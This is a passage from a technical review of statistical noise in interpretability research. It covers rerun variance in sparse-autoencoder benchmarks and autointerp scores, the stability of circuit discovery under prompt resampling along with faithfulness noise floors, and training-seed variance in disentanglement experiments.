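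The 2S − 2 degrees of freedom apply when s is pooled from the runs being compared, which also makes an estimate from another SAE unnecessary. If the old s from five runs is used instead, it has 4 degrees of freedom, and the multiplier for five runs is 1.76.

Extra runs take fairly little time and money. All the reruns on four SAEs took about 40 hours on one high-end GPU, plus about $30 for the language models that judge autointerp. Training a single SAE for one of the comparisons below took about 12 hours.

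### Telling similar SAEs apart

A benchmark with little rerun noise is of limited use if the SAEs that people want to compare score nearly the same. Chanin trained four SAEs of deliberately different designs and scored 28 snapshots of each during training. For every metric, he divided the spread between the SAEs' average scores by the jitter between successive snapshots of one SAE. The ratio was 14.2 for the reconstruction error and 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, but only 1.8 for autointerp, even though autointerp had one of the lowest CVs. TPP and SCR had a more basic problem, which was that with 50 or more deleted features, both scores fell during training for all four SAEs.

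The second comparison was closer to everyday research. It used four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, a design in which the first features also form smaller SAEs of their own. The versions differed only in how many of these smaller SAEs each training step used. Each version had three training seeds, and each of the 12 runs contributed nine snapshots after a warm-up, which gave 108 scores per metric. Chanin split the variance of these scores into three shares:

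| Metric | Between versions | Between training seeds | Between snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Autointerp | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| SCR, N = 10 | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 5% | 71% | 24% |

Only the first share helps in choosing a version. Chanin took 20% as the threshold for a clear signal. In a simulation with pure noise, the share exceeded 20% in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials. Seven of the 34 metrics passed. Four came from the reconstruction group, including the proportion of features that are ever active. The other three were sae-probes with k = 1, sae-probes with k = 5, and RAVEL disentanglement.

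The simulation was too lenient because it treated all 108 scores as independent, although the nine snapshots of each run share a training seed. If a metric varied only between seeds, chance alone would typically give the versions a share of about 20%. Comparing the versions with the training seeds directly is safer. When the versions do not differ, three times their share divided by the seeds' share is usually near 1 and exceeds 4.07 only 5% of the time. This ratio is about 10 and 8 for the two sae-probes scores but only 2.9 for RAVEL disentanglement, so the evidence that the versions differ is weak for RAVEL.

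For sparse probing with k = 1, the training seed accounts for 71% of the variance, and rerunning the evaluation would not remove that share. Reconstruction hardly depends on the seed. This may be because the features shared by different training seeds carry most of the signal needed for reconstruction, as Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*.

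For nine of the 34 metrics, including SCR with N = 10, the best version was different for each of the three training seeds. Chanin points out that picking winners at random would give three different winners 38% of the time. For another nine metrics, the same version was best for all three seeds, whereas chance would predict about two such metrics.

### Repeatable scores that are not valid

A score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin used a program to make artificial activation vectors by adding up known feature directions, 16,384 in all. He trained 35 SAEs on these vectors and measured their true quality with a version of the MCC from the previous section, which compares each SAE's decoder directions with the known ones. He then scored the same SAEs with versions of three benchmarks. A good benchmark should rank the SAEs in roughly the order of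 their true quality, giving a rank correlation near 1.

Sparse probing tracked true quality reasonably well. With k = 16, the rank correlation between the two was 0.49 on tasks about single true features and 0.87 on tasks about combinations of them. On the single-feature tasks, however, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 while true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the benchmark could barely separate good SAEs from better ones.

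TPP had a correlation of −0.03 at N = 10. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 at N = 10 but −0.64 at N = 500, so better SAEs tended to score lower at N = 500. Even at N = 10, a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true directions scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

He also reports that the correlation for SCR with N = 10 varied from 0.90 to −0.10 between variants of the artificial data. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation from five items has a standard error of about 0.5 when there is no relationship, so this difference is weak evidence. Autointerp and RAVEL need real text and a real language model, so they could not be tested on the artificial data.

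A second test used a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B and two damaged versions of it. One had random weights, adjusted so that about as many features were active as before. The other kept its encoder but had its decoder rows shuffled, so each feature pointed in the wrong direction. All three were run three times on a reduced set of benchmarks. The SD column gives the spread for the intact SAE, and the last column divides that spread by the gap between the intact and random SAEs.

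| Benchmark | Intact SAE | SD | Random weights | Shuffled decoder | SD as share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.004 | 0.744 | 0.857 | 4% |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.010 | 0.694 | 0.790 | 10% |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.004 | 0.291 | 0.290 | 1% |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | 0.025 | −0.002 | −0.002 | 12% |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 66% |

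Shuffling the decoder ruins an SAE's reconstructions but did not change its scores on sparse probing, autointerp or sae-probes. These benchmarks depend only on which features are active, which the encoder alone determines. RAVEL and SCR detected the damage easily. TPP also fell, from 0.046 to 0.004, but this drop is not much larger than its rerun noise.

The random SAE is a null baseline, as described in the previous section. Relative to the gap between the random and intact SAEs' scores, autointerp and SCR are about equally noisy. Autointerp appears about nine times as stable by CV (1.3% versus 12% in this table), but this is misleading because a random SAE already scores 0.694 on autointerp, so most of the scale from 0 to 1 lies below the baseline.

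### How stable is the score of a single feature?

Autointerp scores are also popular for judging individual features. The procedure has three steps. A program collects texts that activate the feature, a language model called the explainer writes a short description of what they have in common, and a second language model, the scorer, tests the description. Van der Ben and colleagues studied four versions of the last step:

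- In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature responds, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values.
- In detection, the scorer separates 10 texts that activate the feature from 10 random ones, and guessing gives 0.5.
- In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the highlighted words in a text are the ones that activate the feature.
- In purity, the scorer marks which texts express the described concept, and the score is high if the feature responds most strongly to those texts.

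They applied all four to SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with roughly 160 to 270 features per experiment. Each experiment varied one part of the procedure and held the rest fixed. The variations were four text corpora, five random draws of 10 texts from the 100 that activate a feature most, two explainers, and three paraphrases of each description.

To measure how consistently features keep their scores, they used the intraclass correlation (ICC), applied earlier to programming problems. Here it is the share of score variance that comes from stable differences between features. The rest is variance within features, such as changes in a feature's score from one draw to another. If the stable part of the scores has an SD of 0.10 across features, and each feature's scores vary across draws with an SD of 0.10, the ICC is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5. By the usual convention,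 values below 0.5 are poor and values of 0.75 or above are good. Each cell below gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
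| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description made little difference except in fuzzing, but drawing new texts left the scores of individual features nearly unrelated between draws. On Pythia, the ten best features from two draws had fewer than one in common on average in simulation, detection and purity. When only the paraphrase changed, about nine of the ten stayed the same in detection.

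A new draw can also change the description, but this is a smaller problem. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to almost the same description, of algebraic equations and variable assignments. The simulation scores still ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, so the variation must have come from the texts used in the test.

In their main text, van der Ben and colleagues attribute 59% of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores to the draw, but their detailed table gives 50%, with an interval from 46% to 54%. The table attributes 2% to the SAE's architecture. These shares exclude the stable differences between features, and they are not directly comparable. Judging by the published averages, the share for the draw includes changes in individual features' scores, whereas the share for architecture can reflect only differences between averages, because different SAEs have no features in common.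 Most single-feature noise cancels in an average, so the shares overstate how much the draw affects a comparison of two SAEs' average scores.

### When averaging over features helps

Suppose a rerun moves each feature's score by a random amount of its own and also shifts all the scores together. For the average over L features,

rerun variance of the average = shared variance + single-feature variance / L

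Chanin's autointerp score is a form of detection that tests 1,000 randomly chosen features on 14 texts each. If the scorer is right 84% of the time and its errors are independent, the score of a single feature has an SD of up to √(0.84 × 0.16 / 14) = 0.098. Dividing by √1,000 gives 0.003 for the average, close to the 0.004 he measured. A single feature's score is about 30 times as noisy as the average, so a procedure precise enough to compare SAEs can still be far too noisy to compare individual features. Two features would need to differ by about 0.27 before rerun noise became an unlikely explanation. Reducing the SD of a single feature to 0.02 would take around 340 texts per feature.

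Detection scores in the other study behaved similarly, with Pythia's average staying between 0.611 and 0.629 over five draws while the features changed rank. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude more generally that average scores are stable and hide the instability of individual features. When the draw changes, that holds for detection and fuzzing but not for simulation and purity. Pythia's average simulation score was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. Independent noise in some 240 features would have moved the average by only about 0.02, so nearly all of this difference came from a shift shared across features.

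The shift is also suspiciously regular. The five draws ranked in the same order for both language models, with averages of 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 for Pythia and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 for Apertus. Purity shows the same kind of agreement. Two unrelated models should not agree on which random draws score higher. Perhaps the program reused its random seed for every feature, so that each draw took texts from the same ten positions in every feature's list of 100.

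This also affects the ICCs, because the version used for draws counts a shared shift as variation within features, even though the shift doesn't change their ranking. By a rough calculation from the published averages and SDs, removing the shift raises the ICC for simulation from −0.02 to about 0.12 for Pythia, and from −0.05 to about 0.04 for Apertus. Both are still very low, so the warning against picking out individual features still applies.

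Averages can also change when a less visible setting does. The same Apertus SAE averaged 0.70 for detection in the comparison of architectures and 0.62 in the comparison of explainers, although both averages came from the same corpus and explainer. The difference is as large as the biggest gap between architectures, possibly because some features had fewer than ten example texts in one of the experiments. A rerun SD of 0.004 would not reveal such a shift, so it is safe to compare SAEs only if they went through exactly the same procedure.

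### Noise or a real difference between texts

Variation between draws or paraphrases is noise, since neither changes the feature. Variation between explainers is less clearly noise, because a better explainer may write better descriptions, which should score higher on average. The score therefore measures the feature and the explainer together.

Some of the variation between corpora may be real. One Pythia feature responded to bacteria and infections in most corpora and to computer viruses in a collection of program code, and its simulation scores stayed between 0.69 and 0.88. Another scored 0.81 on the Pile, a mixed collection of text, and 0.44 on Wikipedia, where its description also changed. This second feature may respond to something more definite in one kind of text than in the other. If so, both scores are correct, and averaging them would hide the difference.

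Van der Ben and colleagues argue that such specialisation cannot explain everything, because scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which they regard as similar. They cite an overlap of 0.68 times chance between the top ten features in simulation. This equals their average for Pythia over all pairs of corpora, including the pairs with program code, so it shows little about the Pile and C4 in particular.

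A new corpus also brings new texts, so the low ICCs for corpora must include some noise from the choice of texts. This experiment used only one set of texts per corpus, so it cannot separate that noise from real dependence on the kind of text. Taking several draws from each corpus would make this possible. If scores differ more between corpora than between draws from the same corpus, the excess is due to the kind of text.

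Which features receive a score also depends on the corpus. Of the Pythia features, 258 were active at least once in the Pile sample but only 215 in the Wikipedia sample, and 190 were active in all four samples. An average over all active features therefore covers a different set in each corpus, so a fair comparison should use only the features active in every corpus.

Always using the ten texts that activate a feature most, as the corpus experiment did, avoids noise from the draw because a rerun selects the same texts. However, the average simulation score for Pythia on the Pile is then 0.71, compared with 0.19 over the five random draws. The fixed choice measures how well a description fits a feature's strongest responses, which is an easier test. The score also depends on which 10,000 text snippets were sampled, and measuring how much would require a new sample.

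## Resampling data and interventions in circuit analysis

In the SAE experiments, the SAE stayed fixed and only its score varied. Circuit analysis also depends on sampled text, but a new sample of prompts can change the circuit itself as well as its score.

### Circuits, patching and faithfulness

A language model consists of components connected by edges, each of which carries the output of one component to a later one. GPT-2 small, which researchers still use as a test case, has 32,491 edges. A circuit is a subset of a model's edges that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour.

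A standard task is to continue the text "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". The model computes a number called a logit for each candidate next word. The logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Tom" measures how much more likely the model is to output the right name than the wrong one.

Activation patching measures how much one edge contributes to this preference:

1. Run the model on the prompt and note the logit difference.
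2. Run it on a counterfactual prompt, in which "Tom gave" becomes, say, "Lucy gave", and store what every edge carries.
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace the value on one edge with its stored counterfactual value.

The edge's importance is the logit difference in step 3 minus the one in step 1. If the logit difference falls from 3.0 to 2.6, the importance is −0.4. Measuring importance this way takes a separate run for every edge, so most researchers use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates every edge's importance at once from gradients. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradients over several steps between the two prompts. Researchers then average each edge's importance over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest absolute averages.

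To test a circuit, they set every edge outside it to its counterfactual value. The usual score is faithfulness, given here as in Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)]

Here m(G) is the logit difference of the full model, m(C) is the logit difference with only the circuit intact, and m(∅) is the logit difference with every edge replaced. If these are 3.0, 2.4 and 0.2, the faithfulness is 2.2/2.8 = 0.79. The full model scores 1 and the empty circuit scores 0, but other circuits can score below 0 or above 1. In one set of experiments by Rai and colleagues, 125 of 817 scores fell outside this range, with a minimum of −0.85 and a maximum of 2.49.

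### Where the random draws enter

The prompts are usually a random sample, because a program fills templates with random names, places and objects. The counterfactual prompts add a second random draw. Rai and colleagues pick the replacement name at random from a fixed list, but they fix the random seed, so reruns do not show this variation.

Selecting edges by their average importance then means that a small error in an average can add an edge to the circuit or remove one. Méloux and colleagues computed exact importances on GPT-2 small and found that an edge's SD across prompts was often about half its mean. For EAP's estimates, the SD often exceeded the mean. Suppose the SD equals the mean and we average over 100 prompts, so each average has a standard error of 10% of the mean. Two edges with true importances of 0.100 and 0.095 and independent errors would be ranked in the wrong order about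 36% of the time. When that happens and the cut-off falls between them, the wrong edge enters the circuit.

### How far resampling changes a circuit

To measure the effect, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap. They created 100 datasets by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement, and repeated the whole discovery procedure on each. They did this with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were the one described above, subject-verb agreement, and completing a year so that it is later than one in the prompt. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts.

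They compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges across both. Two circuits of 20 edges that share 15 have a Jaccard index of 15/25 = 0.6. Their second measure, circuit error, is the fraction of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error | CV of circuit error |
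|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.123 |
| Newly generated dataset | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.094 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.134 |

With a Jaccard index of 0.561, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges.

The rows are not fully comparable because the paraphrasing experiment left out subject-verb agreement, on which the Llama circuits had errors of 0.74 to 0.80. On the five combinations of model and task that all three rows cover, the mean errors are 0.38, 0.16 and 0.15, and the mean Jaccard indices are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

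Bootstrap samples gave less stable circuits than new datasets, which is still odd because a bootstrap sample is meant to imitate a new dataset. Méloux and colleagues take the high errors as a sign that circuits do not generalise to small changes in the data. But the errors were about as high for circuits from the original data. For Llama-3.2-1B on the names task, the error was 0.65 without resampling, 0.66 with bootstrap samples and 0.15 with newly generated datasets. The original and generated datasets probably differed in some other way, such as their size, so the table is weak evidence about which kind of resampling makes circuits less stable.

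As with the SAE benchmarks, a small mean inflates the CV, so accurate circuits look unstable. On subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small had a mean error of 0.08 and an SD of 0.022, for a CV of 0.29. On the names task, Llama-3.2-1B had a larger SD, 0.050, but a CV of only 0.08 because its mean error was 0.66.

The Jaccard index depends on circuit size. GPT-2 small scored 1.00 on subject-verb agreement, where its circuit was a single edge. Without that case, the bootstrap average falls from 0.56 to 0.50. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. A circuit of seven edges, typical for Llama on the names task, falls below this threshold if one edge is replaced (6/8 = 0.75), whereas a circuit of 200 edges can have 22 replaced and still meet it.

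Whether an unstable list of edges matters depends on the claim being made. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), circuits from two samples of examples had Jaccard indices of 0.58 on one task and 0.77 on another. The researchers used the circuits to build steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. These vectors were nearly the same for both samples, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97. Two samples are few, but the result suggests that a circuit's overall effect can be stable even when the edges it includes vary.

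Part of the instability comes from the gradient approximation, and a better approximation can reduce it without more prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that EAP-IG gives every step between the two prompts equal weight, even if the edge's value hardly changes in that step. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by the change in that step. For each comparison, they drew four datasets of 1,000 prompts and found that the circuits from CEAP overlapped about as much as those from EAP-IG or more.

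Differences between templates would remain even with more prompts or better gradients. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt, the subject-verb templates for GPT-2 small fell into two groups with almost no overlap between them. The model apparently processes these phrasings differently, so an average over templates mixes several circuits. A faithfulness score may not reveal this mixing. Rai and colleagues combined arithmetic problems with questions about which object is in which box, and the single circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box questions. The arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic.

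### Why single prompts get extreme scores

A circuit with good average faithfulness can score very poorly on individual prompts. Wu and colleagues found that scores varied widely even when each prompt had its own circuit of the same target size, so the variation does not arise only because an averaged circuit suits some prompts better than others. Their metric was unfaithfulness, |1 − faithfulness|, where 0 is perfect. Most prompts from one template scored low, but one scored about 20. For that prompt, a 31-edge circuit scored 0.27, while a larger one scored about 80.

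The main cause is the denominator. If we call m(G) − m(∅) the full model's effect and m(C) − m(∅) the circuit's effect, unfaithfulness is the gap between the two effects divided by the size of the full model's effect. Here are three invented prompts:

| Prompt | Full model's effect | Circuit's effect | Gap | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.480 | −0.020 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.390 | −0.010 | 0.025 |
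| 3 | 0.001 | 0.021 | +0.020 | 20 |

The circuit misses the full model's effect by the same amount on prompts 1 and 3, but on prompt 3 the full model has almost no effect. In the real data, too, the extreme scores usually came from prompts where the full model had a tiny effect, although the gap between the circuit and the full model tended to be larger on prompts with a large effect.

Wu and colleagues therefore consider the fluctuation largely benign. That seems right for the absolute gap, but they also show that the ratio is not purely an artefact. On prompts with a small effect, importance is spread over more edges, so a circuit of a given size captures a smaller share of it. When the effect is large, most of the extra contribution comes from the edges that were already strongest.

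The result depends heavily on the order of averaging. The mean of the three unfaithfulness scores in the table is 6.7. Adding up the effects first gives a total of 0.891 for the circuit and 0.901 for the full model, for an unfaithfulness of 0.011. Wu and colleagues recommend the second method because it gives little weight to prompts with almost no effect. However, positive and negative gaps cancel, so a circuit that overshoots on half the prompts and undershoots on the rest can look perfectly faithful. The mean absolute gap, which is 0.017 here, is therefore worth reporting as well.

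### A noise floor for faithfulness

Rai and colleagues wanted to know whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on another, for example when "Person X" replaces a name. They first had to know how much a circuit's score varies merely because the test set is finite. For each version of a task, they took the circuit discovered on it and its 200 test prompts, and then:

1. drew two bootstrap samples of the test prompts;
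2. computed the faithfulness of the same circuit on each sample and noted the absolute difference;
3. repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the differences as the noise floor.

The floor is a bootstrap counterpart to the minimum reliable difference from the previous section. Across 49 cases, it ranged from 1.3 to 21.9 percentage points of faithfulness, with a median of 5.6. If the errors are roughly normal, the median floor corresponds to a standard error of about 2 points.

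A transfer counted as a failure only if the foreign circuit scored below the native one by more than the larger of the two versions' floors. Of 136 pairs of versions, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. Some of these seven pairs failed clearly, with shortfalls of up to 54 points, but in one of the seven a shortfall exceeded the floor by less than a point.

The floor measures only the variation from sampling test prompts. It is probably too strict in one respect, because both circuits are tested on the same prompts and some of that noise cancels in the comparison. But it leaves out the variation from sampling the 600 prompts used to find each circuit. Circuits found on separate halves of the same data had a Jaccard index of only 0.58. On GPT-2 small, a circuit found on one word order of the names task scored 0.89 on prompts with an added filler sentence,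 while the circuit found on that kind of prompt scored 0.56. The gap is 33 points, on a task where no floor exceeded 9.6. A fuller control would find two circuits on separate halves of one version's data and measure the difference between their scores.

One case had a floor of about 122 points. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to say which object was in a box of a given colour, and it answered only 57% of the prompts correctly. Its logit difference barely changed when the edges were replaced, so the denominator of the faithfulness score was close to zero. The native circuit scored 0.57 and a foreign one scored 2.49.

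If we average the effects over n prompts before dividing, the standard error is approximately

SE(faithfulness) = s / (√n × |m(G) − m(∅)|)

where s is the SD across prompts of the circuit's effect minus faithfulness times the full model's effect. Take s = 1 and n = 200. With a denominator of 3.5, the standard error is 0.020 and the noise floor is 5.6 points. With a denominator of 0.16, the standard error is 0.44 and the floor is 122 points. Getting back to 5.6 points would take about 96,000 prompts. The formula is only rough this close to zero, because a resample can push the denominator even nearer to zero or change its sign. Averaging many such ratios does not help much, since a few enormous values dominate the mean. Rai and colleagues excluded the affected pair. In such cases, the three logit differences are more informative than their ratio.

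A score above the noise floor can still favour the wrong circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran several discovery methods with 30 seeds per task and 100 prompts per seed, then compared circuits of equal size from the same method. A faithfulness score based on the full output probabilities gave the better score to the circuit that behaved worse on held-out prompts in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. Some of these reversals may be noise between close scores, which a noise floor would help identify.

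### Random draws and analyst choices

Prompts and replacement names come from a known distribution, so an average over many draws estimates the mean over that distribution. The type of ablation, meaning what replaces the values on the edges outside the circuit, is not drawn from such a distribution. Méloux and colleagues found a circuit error of 0.20 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the years task when they used values from counterfactual prompts, and 0.41 when they used average values for each position in the text. Averaging the two gives about 0.3, which is not the circuit error under either type of ablation.

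*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) already reported lower faithfulness when ablations use values from other prompts than when they use average values. It also reported that faithfulness rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the averages, so the description of the method should also include that number.

One intervention corrupts a prompt by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of each word. We can average results over draws of the noise, but we have to choose its amplitude. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2, so a result at a single amplitude can be misleading.

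*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much such choices can change a conclusion. It searched for circuits for the names task in GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of published settings, including the type of ablation, the evaluation metric and the cut-off. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, produced by 41% of the combinations, placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common, produced by 28%, placed it in the late layers.

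Fixing the evaluation metric lowered this flip rate to 59.4%, and fixing the type of ablation lowered it to 70.1%. Fixing the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, lowered it only to 73.1%. The sample of prompts could still have a large effect. Suppose a new seed picks one of two possible statements at random for every combination of the other settings. Both statements are then equally common under every seed, so fixing the seed leaves the flip rate at 50%, even though redrawing the prompts changes half the statements. Changing the seed while holding every other setting fixed would test the effect directly.

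The 73.2% is also specific to this grid of settings. The cut-off rule rejected 78% of the combinations that used one metric and 0.3% of those that used another, so about half of the surviving combinations share a single metric. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and among circuits of the same size the flip rate was only 27%. Adding another defensible option to the grid could change all these figures. Mahale computes no p-values across combinations because they are a designed set, not a random sample.

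A results table can keep the two kinds of variation apart by giving each type of ablation its own row, with a mean and SD over random draws. *CIRCUS* (2026) similarly summarizes each edge by varying the pruning settings and reporting the share of settings in which the edge survives. An edge with a share of 1 does not depend on the pruning settings tried, but it may still depend on the prompts, because all the settings start from the same importance scores.

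## Retraining experiments and the size of training-seed variance

The last two sections covered rerun noise in models that were already trained. A claim that one training method beats another must also account for variation between training seeds. This variation is usually much larger than rerun noise for disentanglement metrics, but it can be much smaller for image-classifier accuracy. The reason for this difference helps predict how other metrics will behave.

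### Fifty seeds for every setting

The largest retraining experiment on disentanglement dates from 2018. Locatello and colleagues took six methods for training variational autoencoders, each of which changes the training objective in a different way to encourage disentanglement. A setting called the regularisation strength controls how much weight this change gets. They tried six strengths per method and trained every combination with 50 seeds on seven datasets:

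6 methods × 6 strengths × 50 seeds × 7 datasets = 12,600 models

The researchers kept the network architecture, optimiser and batch size the same throughout and scored every model with six metrics. The whole experiment took about two and a half years of GPU time. The extended 2020 version added an eighth dataset, of robot arm photographs, and a seventh metric, the IRS.

Fifty seeds give the SD within one setting to about 10%, compared with about 50% for three seeds. The scores of the six methods overlapped heavily, and a run with a good seed and a poor strength often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good strength. Locatello and colleagues used one seed to pick the best-scoring setting, then compared that setting under another seed with a randomly chosen model. On the same metric and dataset, the picked setting did at least as well as the random model in 80.7% of trials.

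### How much of the variance the settings explain

To put a number on the role of the seed, they fitted an ordinary least-squares regression for each metric and dataset. The only input was the name of the method. Such a regression predicts the average score of each category, so it measures how much of the variance lies between the category averages:

share explained = 1 − (squared distances from category averages) / (squared distances from overall average)

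A second regression treated every combination of method and strength as its own category. Here is an invented example with two methods:

| Method | Strength | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | weak | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| P | strong | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Q | weak | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Q | strong | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The squared distances from the overall average of 0.70 sum to 0.12. The squared distances from the two method averages, 0.65 and 0.75, sum to 0.10, so the method explains 17% of the variance. The squared distances from the four averages in the last column sum to 0.02, so method and strength together explain 83%, and the remaining 17% is between seeds.

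In the real data, the method explained 37% of the variance on average, and method and strength together explained 59%. Locatello and colleagues attribute the other 41% to the random seed. They conclude that the method matters less than the seed and the strength. This is true of the seed and strength combined (63% against 37%), but the method's share is close to the seed's alone and larger than the 22 points that strength adds.

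The 41% is also an upper limit on the seed's share of the variance, because it includes everything else that varies within a setting, such as rerun noise in the metric. Scoring the same models twice gives a rough estimate of that noise. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of r, rerun noise makes up about 1 − r of the total variance. A correlation of 0.95 would leave 36% for the seed, and noise could account for the whole 41% only if the correlation were as low as 0.59. The two scorings with 10,000 examples agreed well, so most of the 41% probably comes from training.

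The averages hide large differences between metrics and datasets. The table gives the share that method and strength explain together.

| Metric | Cars3D | 3D Shapes | dSprites | Scream-dSprites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-diff | 4% | 61% | 59% | 93% |
| Z-min Variance | 42% | 53% | 54% | 83% |
| DCI disentanglement | 69% | 78% | 77% | 74% |
| MIG | 59% | 59% | 72% | 66% |
| SAP | 17% | 35% | 56% | 75% |

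A low share can mean that seeds matter a great deal, or only that all the models scored nearly the same, in which case even slight rerun noise would make up much of the unexplained variance. A high share can come from one bad method. One of the six methods performed poorly on Scream-dSprites, which places the dSprites shapes on patches of Munch's painting, and that probably accounts for some of the high figures.

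The averages also depend on which metrics are included. The text of the extended version repeats the 37% and 59%, but the shares in Locatello and colleagues' updated table average 43% and 64%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the IRS, for which method and strength explain 90% of the variance. Without the IRS, the averages are 38% and 60%.

Anyone repeating this analysis with fewer seeds would need to correct for the variance explained by chance. If the scores were pure noise, fitting 36 averages to 1,800 of them would explain only about 2% of the variance, but with three seeds per combination it would explain 33%.

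### Eight seeds, each scored repeatedly

Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, compared the two sources of variance directly. They trained four kinds of variational autoencoder on dSprites and 3D Shapes, using eight seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They scored each of the 64 models repeatedly with Z-diff, Z-min Variance, the MIG and their own metric, UniBound. For each factor, UniBound takes the information about it in one code dimension and subtracts the information in all the other dimensions together, whereas the MIG subtracts only the information in the second most informative dimension.

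They plotted every model's repeated scores side by side and found that evaluation caused much less variation than training. They report no numbers, so the exact ratio is unknown, but the result covers four metrics and two datasets.

Training was so variable that their main figures show only the best four of the eight seeds for each metric. If scores are normally distributed, selecting seeds this way raises the average by about 0.7 SDs and shrinks the SD by nearly 40%. Because the seeds are chosen separately for each metric, the results for two metrics can also come from different models. The plots of all eight seeds, which appear only in the appendix, better show how a method typically performs.

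For a claim about a method, compute is better used on more training seeds than on more reruns. If the rerun SD is a quarter of the training SD, as in the earlier nested example, going from eight seeds to nine lowers the variance of the method mean by 11%, almost twice as much as unlimited reruns would.

### Retraining studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have used the same design on image generators and language models. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained one image generator with 25 seeds, drew ten sets of images from each trained model, and scored each set with the FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. Retraining moved the score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images did. If this is a ratio of SDs, new draws account for about 9% of the variance of a single score. The rerun SD was about 0.4% of the score for all 25 models, so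 a pilot on one model would have given a fair estimate of the rerun SD for the others.

*Projected Distillation* (2026), which trains language models on hard problems, reports a more extreme case. Three training seeds scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on a set of 500 mathematics problems, an SD of 0.24. Repeated sampling from one fixed model typically gave a standard error of only 0.006. The paper puts the ratio at roughly fifty, which is too high for a ratio of SDs because it uses a standard error for the sampling noise. Most of the spread between seeds comes from one bad run, and three seeds are too few to tell whether such failures happen in one run in three or one in twenty.

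The same paper reports that scores changed slightly between identical evaluations even when the model always chose its most likely next word. A metric without random draws can therefore still vary slightly between runs, so it is worth running twice to check.

When retraining is too expensive, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much a score varies over the last few checkpoints of a single training run. For representation metrics, this can miss most of the variation between seeds. In Chanin's panel of sparse autoencoders, one-feature probing varied far more between training seeds than between snapshots, although he notes that three seeds per version give only imprecise estimates of each source's share of the variance.

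### When rerun noise can be larger

When the rerun SD exceeds the training SD, the most likely reason is a small evaluation sample. For many metrics, the rerun SD is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so scoring 100 examples instead of 10,000 can make it ten times as large. A rerun SD of 0.005 would then become 0.05, larger than a training SD of 0.04.

With 100 examples, Z-min Variance and the IRS ranked the models most consistently, followed by DCI and the MIG. The consistency of Z-min Variance is surprising given its large errors on constructed codes, but a ranking can stay the same despite such errors when the models differ greatly.

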